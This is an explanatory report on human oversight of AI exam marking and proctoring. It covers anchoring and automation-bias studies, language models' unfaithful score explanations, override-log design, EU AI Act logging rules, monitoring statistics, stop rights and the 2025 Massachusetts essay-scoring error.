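| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The fuller displays helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, so they did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Showing evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right, did no detectable harm when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 73.3%. Showing a verdict with a confidence value, even without any reasoning, also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. The confidence values were mostly low, so showing people that the AI was uncertain was not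 enough to protect them from its errors.

Jain and colleagues then combined people and the AI by sending only the low-confidence sentences to people who saw the evidence. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But this result used the majority verdict of several checkers for each sentence, so a board that pays for one reviewer per essay could not expect the same gain.

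In a later round, when people from the same pool had become better at the task with practice, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. Exam reviewers are usually practised markers, so the later round may be the better guide to how they would respond.

For an essay, the nearest equivalent to evidence without a verdict would be to highlight the passages relevant to each criterion and hide the AI's mark. The comparison is imperfect because the fact-checkers received information they might not have found, while an examiner already has the whole essay and might skip the parts that aren't highlighted.

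Explanations may help reviewers only when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. If the explanation is that a pupil copied a paragraph from the question paper, a reviewer can compare the two texts in seconds. But to check an explanation that the argument lacks depth, the reviewer has to read the essay, which takes about as much effort as marking it.

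### Why a language model's reasons may not explain its mark

A language model writes its reasons for a mark the way it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next. If it gives the mark first, it writes the reasons afterwards, and they may not describe how it produced the mark. If it gives the reasons first, they can affect the mark, but so can features of the essay that the reasons don't mention.

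One way to test a stated reason for a score is to remove the text it refers to and see whether the score changes. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to nine language models. Each model read text from mathematics lessons, rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7, and listed the ten sentences that had most influenced its rating. The researchers then deleted these sentences one at a time and had the model rate the remaining text.

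Each deletion changed the rating by 0.003 to 0.039 points on average, depending on the model, so removing all ten moved it by less than half a point on average. Deleting random sentences had almost no effect on the three models tested that way, so the lists contained some influential text.

Bueno and colleagues also used SHAP on smaller models trained on human ratings. SHAP estimates how much each part of a text contributes to a score. Its lists shared only one or two sentences out of ten with the language models' lists. Yet deleting the sentence that SHAP ranked first often caused a large change in the language models' ratings too, which suggests that those ratings depended on sentences missing from the language models' own lists. This is weaker evidence about exam marking, because the texts were conversations and none of the language models rated them more accurately than guessing the same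 rating every time would have.

Essay marks can have a similar problem when an AI reports a separate judgement for each criterion. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 language models as they marked answers from a Taiwanese test of English. They compared each model's internal activity on good answers with its activity on versions with worse grammar, and treated the difference as the model's "direction" for grammar. They did the same for vocabulary and other criteria, then added these directions to the model's activity while it marked.

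If grammar worked as a separate control, adding the grammar direction to an answer with bad grammar should have raised its mark more than adding the vocabulary direction. On average, the direction that matched the answer's weakness raised the mark by only 0.0074 of a point more, less than 2% of its total effect. The models seemed to have something closer to a single control for quality. A printed comment that an essay "lost two marks for grammar" might therefore describe a separate decision that the model never made.

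The study used 75 answers and fairly small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the models that exam boards use may behave differently. Huang and colleagues also point out that human markers let their overall impression affect their scores for separate criteria.

The AI's stated reason can still be useful even if it does not explain the mark. Suppose the reason given for the dialogue essay's low mark is that it has no paragraphs. Ruth can check whether that is true and whether it matters under the mark scheme. But she should not conclude that the missing paragraphs caused the low mark, or that adding a rule about dialogues to the prompt would fix it. To test whether they did cause it, someone would have to change only the essay's layout and have the AI mark it again.

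### What each design costs

*AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest time saving in this research. Six assessors at an Australian university marked trainee teachers' portfolios, first without AI and then with a tool that suggested scores, quoted evidence and drafted feedback. They had to form their own judgement before looking at the tool's output. Average time fell from 78.8 minutes to about 13, and the assessors reported much less mental effort.

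The assessors used different portfolios in the two conditions and all did the AI-supported condition second, so easier portfolios or practice could explain some of the change. The times with AI were also approximate. Ersozlu and colleagues attribute the time saved mainly to less writing, which would not help a board whose examiners only enter marks. They also report greater consistency, but their figures are about the feedback, which covered an average of 6.8 of the seven professional standards with AI and 5.3 without it. All six assessors also used sub-headings with AI. These results do not show that the assessors would have given the same portfolio the same mark.

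The study did not measure whether assessors detected AI errors. It had no planted mistakes and no agreed correct marks to compare with the assessors' marks. The AI and the assessors disagreed in 15% of the judgements compared, but nobody established which was right. An assessor who accepted a plausible but wrong draft would have saved as much time as one who checked a good draft properly.

| Design | Reviewer's time | Evidence that it helps people catch AI errors |
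|---|---|---|
| AI mark first | Lowest if the check is brief | Weak, with a known risk of anchoring |
| Human mark first, then AI | A full marking plus a comparison | Mixed results in other tasks |
| Parallel marking | A full marking, plus another when the marks differ too much | Prevents anchoring, but the pilots did not measure errors caught |
| AI reasons and confidence added | A little extra reading | Helped when the AI was right and harmed when it was wrong |
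| Evidence without a verdict | Time to check the passages | Helped less practised fact-checkers only |

Suppose a board has 10,000 essays, each of which takes five minutes to mark. Marking each essay once without AI would take examiners 833 hours, while spending one minute checking each AI mark would take 167 hours. If examiners marked every essay first and then spent a minute on the AI's mark, the total would be 1,000 hours. Parallel marking would take 958 hours if 15% of essays needed another reading. The last two designs protect the examiner's independence but would take longer than marking without AI, so the board would need more accurate marks to justify them.

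A compromise is to have examiners mark a random 20% of the essays before seeing the AI's mark and give the others a one-minute check, which would take 333 hours. Because the essays are split at random, the AI should have about the same error rate in both groups. If examiners changed 12% of its marks in the first group and only 4% in the second, the board would have good reason to suspect that the quick check was letting errors through. It could then use planted cases to find out how many of the extra changes were real corrections.

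## Override logs: what to record and how to read them

An override log records each human review of an AI output, including those where the reviewer agreed, with the reason and the final outcome. An exam board needs one to compare how often examiners change the AI's marks when they mark first (say, 12%) and when they only check quickly (say, 4%). Marking software has to store the mark it will release, but the mark, the examiner's name and the time are not enough to distinguish careful review from routine approval.

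### What a useful entry contains

The two entries below describe the same event. Ruth read the essay written as a dialogue, disagreed with the AI's score of 11 out of 30 and entered 19.

| Field | Useful entry | Nearly empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Script 40718, English paper 2, question 5 | Script 40718 |
| Reviewer and authority | Reviewer 22, may change any mark on this question | Reviewer 22 |
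| System version | Engine 3.2, mark scheme of 14 May | "AI" |
| AI output and confidence | 11 out of 30, confidence 91% | Blank |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | Essay from 10:02, AI mark and confidence from 10:08 | Blank |
| Time spent | 7 minutes | Blank |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's mark | 19 | Blank |
| Judgement after seeing it | 19 | 19 |
| Decision | Override | "Reviewed" |
| Reason | The two speakers develop a single argument, and the mark scheme allows any form | "Other" |
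| Evidence cited | Lines 14 to 31; mark scheme, level 4 | Blank |
| Later reversal | None; a senior examiner agreed on 3 July | Blank |
| Final outcome | 19 in the results released on 20 August | Blank |

The nearly empty entry omits the AI's mark, so a reader can't tell that Ruth disagreed with the AI. It also doesn't show whether the candidate received the 19. Daniel's corrections never reached the candidates, yet he would leave the same entry. The log should therefore take the final outcome from the results system, not the review screen.

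The system version matters because a new model or prompt can change the errors an engine makes. If Ruth's board updates its engine partway through marking, it needs to be able to separate earlier reviews from later ones. It also needs to know what reviewers saw on the screen, since a confidence value or a fluent justification can affect how they judge an answer.

Reviewers can measure anchoring if the log records their judgement both before and after they see the AI's mark. Where they see the AI's mark from the start, the log should record that there was no earlier judgement. If the software instead copied the final mark into that field, every such reviewer would appear unaffected by anchoring.

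The reason logged for an override should be about the answer and the mark scheme. Ruth knows why the essay deserves 19, but she can only guess why the engine gave it 11. If she cites the lines that persuaded her, a colleague can check her decision in a couple of minutes.

The entry includes Ruth's name and authority because a name alone does not show that she could change anything. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* lists five pieces of evidence of human oversight: a named reviewer, their decision authority, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

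*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible for what, and that a log of inputs, outputs and errors will not reveal them. It proposes recording each transfer of authority, each oversight checkpoint and who owned the final decision. It also proposes comparing the role an organisation declares for its AI with the role the AI has in practice. For example, an exam board might describe its engine as advisory even though the engine's mark stood in 99.9% of logged cases. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a legal case about Air Canada, so the proposed schema still needs testing in real work.

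### Why agreements belong in the log

An override log is more useful if it also records the reviews where the reviewer agreed with the AI. A board needs the total number of reviews to calculate the override rate, since 40 overrides is 20% of 200 reviews but 0.2% of 20,000. The agreements also contain all the errors that reviewers missed, so a board that discards those entries can't go back and find them.

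If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, requiring one for every decision would take reviewers about 82 hours for the 9,800 agreements alone. Software can record most of the fields automatically, and the board can ask for written reasons only for overrides and a random 5% of agreements. Explaining the sampled agreements would take about four hours. The request should appear only after the reviewer has decided, because reviewers who saw it earlier would know which cases to read carefully.

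### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has three provisions on logs:

| Provision | Who it binds | Duty | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | None stated |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | Six months |

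Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, subject to other laws, especially on data protection (artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 19). If a candidate sits an exam in June, loses an appeal in November and goes to court in February, logs deleted after six months would be gone in December. An exam board could reasonably argue that an appropriate period lasts until every route of appeal has closed.

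An engine already in use when these duties start on 2 December 2027 may be exempt from them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers older systems only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have their own transitional rule.

None of the three provisions requires an exam board to record what its reviewers decided. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the automatic log is meant to help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and help deployers monitor how the system operates. The log must identify the people who verified a result only if the system is used for remote biometric identification, a category that normally excludes exam software.

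A board could therefore have a complete Article 12 log that doesn't show what its reviewers did. If the engine sends its score of 11 to a separate marking platform and Ruth enters 19 there, the engine's log may not include the 19. The phrase "under its control" leaves another gap when the engine runs on the supplier's servers, because the board may then hold no logs unless its contract entitles it to copies.

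### The draft European standards

European standards could eventually fill in some of the detail, but those on logging and human oversight are still drafts. The published standard on quality management, EN 18286, gives providers a presumption of compliance only with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the catalogue entry from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that sits on the committee, gives an estimate of early 2027 for the remaining standards. Either date would leave exam bodies less than a year to apply the standard.

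The draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. The international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026.

CEN's draft mostly treats an event as a change in the system or its data, such as a drop in accuracy or a change in security status. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system functioned, so that an authority or provider can verify that it operated as intended. Neither definition covers whether a person exercised judgement, and the only section on the people involved in review concerns remote biometric identification.

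Two other details in the draft could still help candidates. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Economic interference with a person's fundamental rights also counts as harm, even if the person is unaware of it. A board might have to consider whether a lost university place qualifies, and whether six months is long enough for a candidate who does not yet know the mark was wrong.

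The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, fits an exam board's needs more closely. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has separate sections on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. It also covers review after the event, overloaded overseers and testing for automation bias. The public could comment on it until 7 October 2026, so its requirements may still change.

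### What an override rate can hide

The figure a board is most likely to take from its log is the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that people changed. It depends on three other rates:

*O* = *e*·*h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Here *O* is the override rate and *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Reviewers correct a proportion *h* of the wrong outputs and mistakenly change a proportion *f* of the right ones. The first term is the rate of useful overrides and the second is the rate of harmful ones.

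Suppose three boards each review 10,000 marks and report an override rate of 2%:

| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate, *e* | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong marks corrected, *h* | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Right marks changed, *f* | 0% | 0% | 2.04% |
| Override rate, *O* | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong marks before review | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong marks after review | 0 | 800 | 400 |

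Board A has a good engine and excellent reviewers. Board B's engine gets 10% of marks wrong and its reviewers correct 20% of those errors, which also gives a 2% override rate but leaves 800 candidates with a wrong mark. Board C's reviewers miss every error and change 200 correct marks to wrong ones, so candidates would have been better off without the review. A regulator who received only the override rates could not tell the three boards apart.

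A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 4% to 2%, the engine may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

Duolingo's proctors, for example, dismissed more genuine copy-typing flags under the new guidelines, but Belzak and colleagues could not tell whether the extra dismissals were right. Only one proctor had reviewed each genuine flag, so they had no second opinion to compare.

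### How blind second marking separates the cases

A board can estimate *e* by having other examiners mark a random sample of the reviewed answers without seeing the AI's mark or the first reviewer's decision. This is a form of read-behind, in which people score a sample of machine-scored answers to monitor the machine. The sample must include answers where the first reviewer agreed with the AI. The board then counts how often the AI's original mark falls outside the permitted tolerance. It must use the original mark because the final one may already include a correction.

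In a sample of 400 essays, Board A would expect to find about eight errors and Board B about 40. The 95% margins of error are roughly 1.4 and 2.9 percentage points, so a sample of this size would normally distinguish the two boards easily. Checking 400 essays at five minutes each would take 33 hours.

In the same sample, the first reviewers at Board B would have corrected about eight of the 40 errors, which gives an *h* of 20%. With only 40 essays, that estimate is rough, with a margin of about 12 points either way. The other 360 essays show how often reviewers changed a right mark to a wrong one, which at Board C would have happened about eight times.

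Second markers make mistakes too. If they disagree with a correct mark 5% of the time and always notice a wrong one, Board A's error rate would appear to be 6.9% instead of 2%, and Board B's 14.5% instead of 10%. The boards would still look different, but Board A would think its engine much worse than it is. A senior examiner can resolve this by rereading the essays where the AI and the second marker differ, without knowing who gave which mark. Board A would have about 28 such essays and Board B about 58.

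Planted cases offer another route, because they measure *h* and *f* directly. A board that knows both can rearrange the formula:

*e* = (*O* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*)

If Board B's reviewers correct 20% of planted errors and leave every right mark alone, its 2% override rate implies an AI error rate of 10%. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones, dividing 2% by 40% gives an estimated error rate of 5%, half the true rate. A board with the resources should use both methods and investigate if the results differ.

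The same approach works for AI proctoring. A second proctor watches flagged and unflagged recordings without knowing which are which. This costs more, and the estimate of *e* will be less certain than for essays because the video will not always show whether someone cheated.

### Other signs of rubber-stamping

Several other log patterns suggest that reviewers are approving outputs without checking them. Each can also have an innocent explanation, so it should prompt a closer look before anyone accuses a reviewer.

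| Pattern | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Very short review times | The answers were blank or very short, or the reviewer read them before the timer started | Compare the time with the length of the answer |
| Identical reasons | Many answers had the same fault, or the menu offered few choices | Reread a sample of the answers |
| A reviewer who never disagrees | The reviewer had few cases, or easy ones | Give the reviewer planted errors |
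| Overrides in one direction only | The engine is consistently too harsh or too generous | Compare the engine's marks with blind second marks |
| Different override rates for different groups of candidates | The engine makes more errors for one group | Estimate *e* and *h* for each group |

Review time is the easiest of these to check. Helen would need to read 625 words a minute to finish a 500-word essay in 48 seconds, much faster than most people can read with care. A long review time proves less, because she may have left the essay open while doing something else.

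A reviewer who never disagrees with the AI is more suspicious the more cases they have reviewed. If the AI is wrong on 2% of essays, a reviewer with 50 randomly chosen essays has a 36% chance of receiving no errors. With 500 essays, the chance is about 0.004%. Never disagreeing is then very hard to explain by luck, though the AI might have become more accurate than the board thinks.

Overrides that only raise marks could mean that reviewers dislike taking points away, or that the engine is much too harsh, as the AI in the physics essay test was without example scripts. With an engine that harsh, a careful reviewer would hardly ever need to lower a mark.

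Differences between groups need the most care, because equal override rates can hide unequal treatment. Suppose the AI is wrong for 5% of one group, and reviewers correct 60% of those errors. For another group, it is wrong for 10%, and reviewers correct 30% of the errors. The override rate is 3% for both, but 2% of the first group and 7% of the second keep a wrong result. In proctoring, the reviewer's background may also matter. Belzak and colleagues cite earlier research in which the nationality of both the proctor and the candidate affected how likely the candidate was to be flagged for breaking the rules, while the candidate's age and gender did not. To investigate such a pattern, a board must be able to link its log to the nationalities of reviewers and candidates, preferably without showing them to the reviewers.

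### How logs go wrong

An override log can become useless when reviewers learn the quickest way to fill it in. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software, which may warn a doctor that two drugs interact and ask for a reason if the doctor prescribes them anyway. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, many of which are irrelevant to the patient. A doctor with dozens of warnings to get through has little reason to choose carefully from the menu of reasons, so the first or default one can end up on cases that have nothing in common.

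The same would happen to an exam board whose software preselects "Agree with AI rationale". The board could remove the default, keep the menu short and ask reviewers to highlight the passage they based their decision on. Highlighting takes a few seconds, and a passage is much easier to check than a code.

Targets for the override rate do more damage, because they affect candidates' marks. Suppose Board A decides that 2% is too low to be credible and asks its reviewers for 5%. The reviewers are already correcting all 200 errors in 10,000 marks, so they can only reach the target by changing 300 marks that were right. A maximum rate discourages reviewers from correcting errors once they approach it. It is safer to judge reviewers on the accuracy of the final marks, as measured by blind second marking or planted cases.

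Detailed logs also let managers monitor staff closely. A manager who can see every pause may start to question slow reviewers, who are sometimes the careful ones. Reviewers who expect questions about short times may leave essays open without reading them, which makes the log less accurate. A board can reduce these risks by looking at the whole team's times first and examining an individual's records only when other evidence justifies it. If the board uses a high-risk AI system to evaluate its reviewers, Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires it, as their employer, to inform them and their representatives first, according to the European Commission.

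A supplier may also want to retrain the engine on the log, treating every mark that a human approved as correct. At Board B, that would include 800 wrong marks, about 8% of the total, all of them the engine's own mistakes, and the engine would learn to repeat them. If the supplier then tested the engine against the approved marks, it would find 98% agreement, because reviewers had changed only 2%, although the engine was right only 90% of the time. If reviewers approved more marks without checking them, measured agreement would rise even if the engine had not improved.

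A board can avoid this by training and testing the engine only on marks that people gave before they saw the AI's, as Texas largely did when it retrained its engine in 2024. These marks are easy to select if the log records each person's judgement both before and after they saw the AI's mark.

### Who may see the log

Candidates have the strongest claim to their own entries. Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them. Knowing that an AI took part is of limited use without the reason for the decision. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* that an examiner's comments on an answer are the candidate's personal data, and the reasons in an override log probably are too. Those comments are also information about the examiner, but a board can usually protect reviewers from harassment by replacing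 their names with a code.

It is harder to decide whether a candidate should see the reviewer's first judgement. If Ruth had recorded 19 and then settled on 15 after seeing the AI's 11, the candidate would have good grounds for an appeal. A board may fear that disclosure would bring many such appeals, or that reviewers would record vague first marks to protect themselves. Those are real drawbacks, but the drop from 19 to 15 is also some of the clearest evidence that the AI influenced the result, and the candidate has no other way to discover it. In proctoring, a board has better reason to withhold some details, such as the exact threshold for a flag, because cheats could use them.

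Auditors need the complete log, including decisions where the reviewer agreed with the AI, deleted entries, and the codes that link each decision to a reviewer. If the board selects the entries, it can leave out awkward ones, so the auditor should draw the sample and compare some entries with the results candidates received.

Deployers must cooperate with the authorities that enforce the AI Act. An authority that asks only for the automatic logs may receive thousands of timestamps and nothing about human judgement, so it would also have to request the override log. It should ask for the results of blind second marking too, because the rates in the override log mean little without them.

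Researchers rarely need to know who a candidate is, so a board could give them the marks, times, versions and decisions without names or exact dates. Removing names may not be enough, because a few other details can identify a reviewer or candidate from a small group. Essays, voices and video are much harder to anonymise, so researchers may have to study them on the board's own systems. If a board keeps the different kinds of data separate, it can delete a recording once appeals have closed and still keep the decision fields it needs to compare one season's reviewing with the next.

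## The right to stop the system

Reviewers can find a fault in an override log that they cannot fix one answer at a time. Someone then needs a stop right, the authority to suspend an AI system, or the release of its results, for a question, a batch of answers or a whole exam. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a way to halt in a safe state, but it does not specify what evidence should prompt a stop or what should happen to candidates afterwards.

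### What an exam body can stop

| What stops | Who needs the authority | What happens to candidates meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | The reviewer or proctor handling the case | That candidate's result waits for a second person |
| One exam question | The chief examiner for the paper | People mark that question, and the engine continues with the others |
| One batch of answers | The manager on duty during marking | The board holds every result in the batch until someone has checked it |
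| One detector | The head of exam security | Candidates continue under the other checks, and the detector's earlier flags have no effect until someone reviews them |
| The whole system | A senior official, with a deputy on call | People take over the marking or monitoring, or results come out late |

A wide stop will usually need a senior person's approval, but the engine keeps marking while staff look for that person. A board can let junior staff order a short hold and leave the decision about a longer stop to a manager. If Ruth finds two more badly undermarked dialogues, for example, she could freeze that question's results for a few hours while the chief examiner reads them. Restarting should require more evidence than stopping. The supplier should not decide alone to restart, because it has an interest in declaring the fault fixed.

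A narrow stop works only if the board knows which answers the fault affects. A mistake in the mark scheme given to the engine will probably affect one question, but a bad software update may affect every answer marked after it. Staff can identify the affected answers if the log records system versions and times; otherwise, the board may have to hold all results.

AI scoring rarely needs an emergency stop during an exam, since the board can save the answers and mark them later. AI proctoring may need one, because a faulty identity check or detector can interrupt candidates as they write. A safe stop means switching off the faulty function, continuing to record, and letting candidates finish without losing work or time. If the recording has failed too, the board needs live proctors or a second sitting.

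Schools in the Buffalo area of New York had to improvise when the state's testing platform failed during English tests. WKBW's *BuffSci principal, students frustrated with state assessment tech glitch* reports that some schools kept logging pupils back in, while one middle school shut its tests down. A pupil there said they sat for about an hour, then waited another 30 minutes for permission to return to class. Testing resumed the next day. A failure in AI proctoring could leave candidates in the same position, although this platform was not an AI system.

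When results are due, a safe halt means no unchecked mark takes effect. The board can release results the fault could not have affected, but if universities fill places as results arrive, candidates whose marks are on hold may miss out on a place. To prevent this, the board would need universities to keep places open for those candidates, or it would have to release everyone's results together. It must also recall any wrong marks it has already released.

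### When the numbers should trigger a stop

Exam bodies usually monitor an engine by comparing its marks with human marks for the same answers. The simplest measure is how often the two agree exactly, but this treats a one-point gap and a six-point gap alike. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) uses the square of each gap, so a six-point gap counts 36 times as much as a one-point gap:

QWK = 1 − *D*/*E*

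*D* is the average squared gap between the engine's mark and the human mark for the same answer. *E* is the average squared gap between each engine mark and the human mark for a randomly chosen answer. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) shows whether the engine is harsher or more generous than people:

SMD = (*M* − *H*)/*s*

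*M* is the engine's average mark, *H* is the human average, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of marks. A positive value means the engine gives higher marks on average than the human markers.

The best-known thresholds come from the American Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), David Williamson (who did not write Ofqual's paper), Xi and Breyer proposed a QWK of at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers. They limited the SMD to 0.15 in either direction, or 0.10 within any group of candidates. The reason for 0.70 is that the engine's marks then account for about half of the variation in human marks (0.70² = 0.49). These are conventions for approving an engine, and an engine that meets them can still give some candidates a very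 wrong mark.

An approved engine can also deteriorate, so a board needs a limit for daily monitoring. Factories use control charts to separate real faults from ordinary variation, and the same method works here. Suppose the engine and human markers normally agree exactly on 70% of answers, and people double-score 400 answers a day. Even if nothing changes, the daily figure will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.70 × 0.30/400), or about 2.3 percentage points. The customary lower limit is three standard deviations below the baseline:

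0.70 − 3 × 0.023 ≈ 0.63

A healthy engine would fall below 63% on only about one day in 700, so a lower figure would justify an immediate hold.

A serious fault can still leave agreement above the limit. If the engine's scores never matched a human's on one question out of 20, expected overall agreement would fall to 66.5%, and the daily figure would have only about an 8% chance of crossing the limit. The engine would have to fail completely on almost 10% of all answers before expected agreement fell to 63%.

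A separate chart for each question would expose that failure on the first day. But with only 20 double-scored answers per question, it would be slow to detect a partial fault. If agreement on one question fell from 70% to 50%, the chart would have about a 13% chance of raising an alarm each day. Twenty charts also produce more false alarms. Over ten days, a healthy engine would have about a 23% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. If one chart raises an alarm, it would be sensible to hold that question's results while an examiner reads the answers.

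Averages can also hide errors that affect one group. In *Statement from Les Perelman, Ph.D., to MA BESE on “Automated Test Scoring”*, Perelman told the Massachusetts education board about two ETS studies in which the engine gave essays by native Mandarin speakers significantly higher marks than human readers did. If an engine scores one group too high and another too low, the overall SMD can be close to zero. Large individual errors can also go undetected. In spring 2024, every question met the Texas Education Agency's full set of performance criteria on the random sample, despite the gaps of two points or more on nearly a tenth of essays.

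A board can therefore add triggers that do not rely on an average agreement rate, such as a single very large gap or a cluster of similar appeals. In 2026, Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, a Texas district, requested rescores of 452 reading tests from grades 3 to 8, and 133 scores changed (29%). Of the 145 high school English tests it had rescored, 11 changed (8%), according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Like other rescore figures, these are not error rates, but a difference that large would be a good reason to check the lower grades first.

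Officials have delayed exam results because of unexpected scores even when people did the marking. In late 2003, Connecticut officials noticed that scores on open-ended questions were substantially lower than in the previous year's pilot, and the state delayed its results, according to Education Week (2004).

### The Massachusetts error of 2025

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state's MCAS test did not match their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) quotes Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, who judged that one essay's score was off by one point and another's by two. She gave a 6 to a third essay, which had received 0 out of 7.

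The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays. A spokesperson for the state education department blamed a technical issue that affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays across 145 districts, and said it was over by early August. The department also said that the score distributions of randomly selected batches were checked a second time. Official results were not due until late September, so the wrong scores seem to have reached schools' preliminary data but not families' final reports.

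If the state's 10% read-behind was spread evenly, about 140 of the wrong marks were among its roughly 75,000 double-scored essays. If people and the engine normally disagree on 30% of essays, the sample would also have contained more than 22,000 ordinary disagreements.

The standard measures would hardly have changed either. Suppose the human and machine marks have the same average, each have a standard deviation of one point, and normally differ by one point on 30% of essays. QWK is then 0.85. If the 1,400 faulty marks were wrong by the same amounts as the three in Lowell, QWK would fall to about 0.84. Even if all 1,400 were too low, the SMD would change by less than 0.01.

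Crocker-Roberge suggested that human checks of only 10% of essays might not yet be enough for high-stakes results. A larger sample would correct more essays, but only about one in 540 would be faulty, so the averages would look much the same. Investigating every gap of five points or more between scores would probably help more, since a 0 beside a 6 is hard to explain as an ordinary difference of opinion.

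The public account does not explain what the technical issue was, when it began or how Cognia identified the 1,400 essays. It is also unclear whether anyone suspended the engine or whether the read-behind sample included any of the faulty marks. If the fault affected one batch after people had finished checking it, the sample might have included none of those marks.

Some published details conflict. Boston.com gives an average of one or two affected students per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. It also says the teacher's mid-July report fell within the period for reporting discrepancies, but Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gives that period as 6 to 11 August. A newsletter from ClassCloud, an AI company, claims that Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine penalised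 pupils for quoting without quotation marks. That would suggest a lasting flaw in the engine's marking, but Boston.com does not report this finding.

Teachers could spot wrong marks because the state had given schools early access to scores and some of the essays. Massachusetts DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025) told schools to expect about half of the essays from grades 3 to 8. The slides listed essays as "hand-scored", although a machine gave the first score in those grades. A teacher who relied on the slides would have had no reason to suspect a software fault.

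The spokesperson described the discrepancy period as one way of checking that scores are accurate. But the department's instructions for 2025 mentioned missing results, wrong pupil IDs and wrong participation status, not essay marks. Schools had four working days to report problems, and the department warned that it would not review late reports. The categories in Massachusetts DESE's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026) still don't include essay marks. The teacher's early report may have worked better than the official route would have.

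There is little public evidence that the state changed its checks afterwards. Massachusetts DESE was still describing a 10% read-behind on 26 September 2025. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Minutes of the Regular Meeting* (2025) from four days later record a discussion of the year's results but not the error. No heading in the department's *Student Assessment Updates* from November 2025 onwards announces a change in essay scoring, although the department could have changed the scoring without announcing it.

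### Who has stopped a system, and why

| Decision | Who had the power | What seems to have moved them | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia rejects automated marking of NAPLAN essays, 2017 | National, state and territory education ministers | Opposition from teachers' groups and a state minister | About three months after they backed a trial in principle |
| England abandons its grading algorithm, 2020 | Ofqual and the education secretary | Public anger over lowered grades | Four days after A-level results |
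| ProctorU withdraws AI-only proctoring, 2021 | The company | Data showing that institutions reviewed few flagged sessions | Unclear |
| New Hampshire returns to human essay scoring, 2024 | The state education department | New essay questions that the engine could not yet score | Decided in advance |

Australia's curriculum authority, ACARA, wanted automated essay marking for NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy test, but could only recommend it to ministers, according to ABC Fact Check. In September 2017, the ministers supported in principle a plan for both a person and a computer to mark each online essay in 2018. Perelman, the critic who also wrote to the Massachusetts board, thought even this would be "extremely foolish" before further studies, The Armidale Express reported. Rob Stokes, the New South Wales education minister, then said ACARA had not convinced him, according to The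 Border Mail.

The ministers rejected automated scoring in December and announced their decision in late January. The NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018) quotes their statement, which left room for a new decision after more research. According to iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*, ACARA had announced its plan almost three years earlier. Since the system had not gone live, human markers were still available and no pupil had to wait for a replacement mark. But the ministers also gave up the planned comparison of human and computer marks, which could have shown whether the objections were right.

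England's 2020 grading algorithm was a statistical model that did not read exam answers, so it was not AI scoring, but abandoning it raised the same questions about who could stop the system and what would replace its grades. Ofqual ran the model under a ministerial direction to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years, so dropping it meant dropping the minister's policy. On 11 August, a week after releasing results, Scotland withdrew the downgrades made by its own system. England still released its A-level grades on 13 August. On 17 August, after protests, it let students keep their teachers' grades where these were higher.

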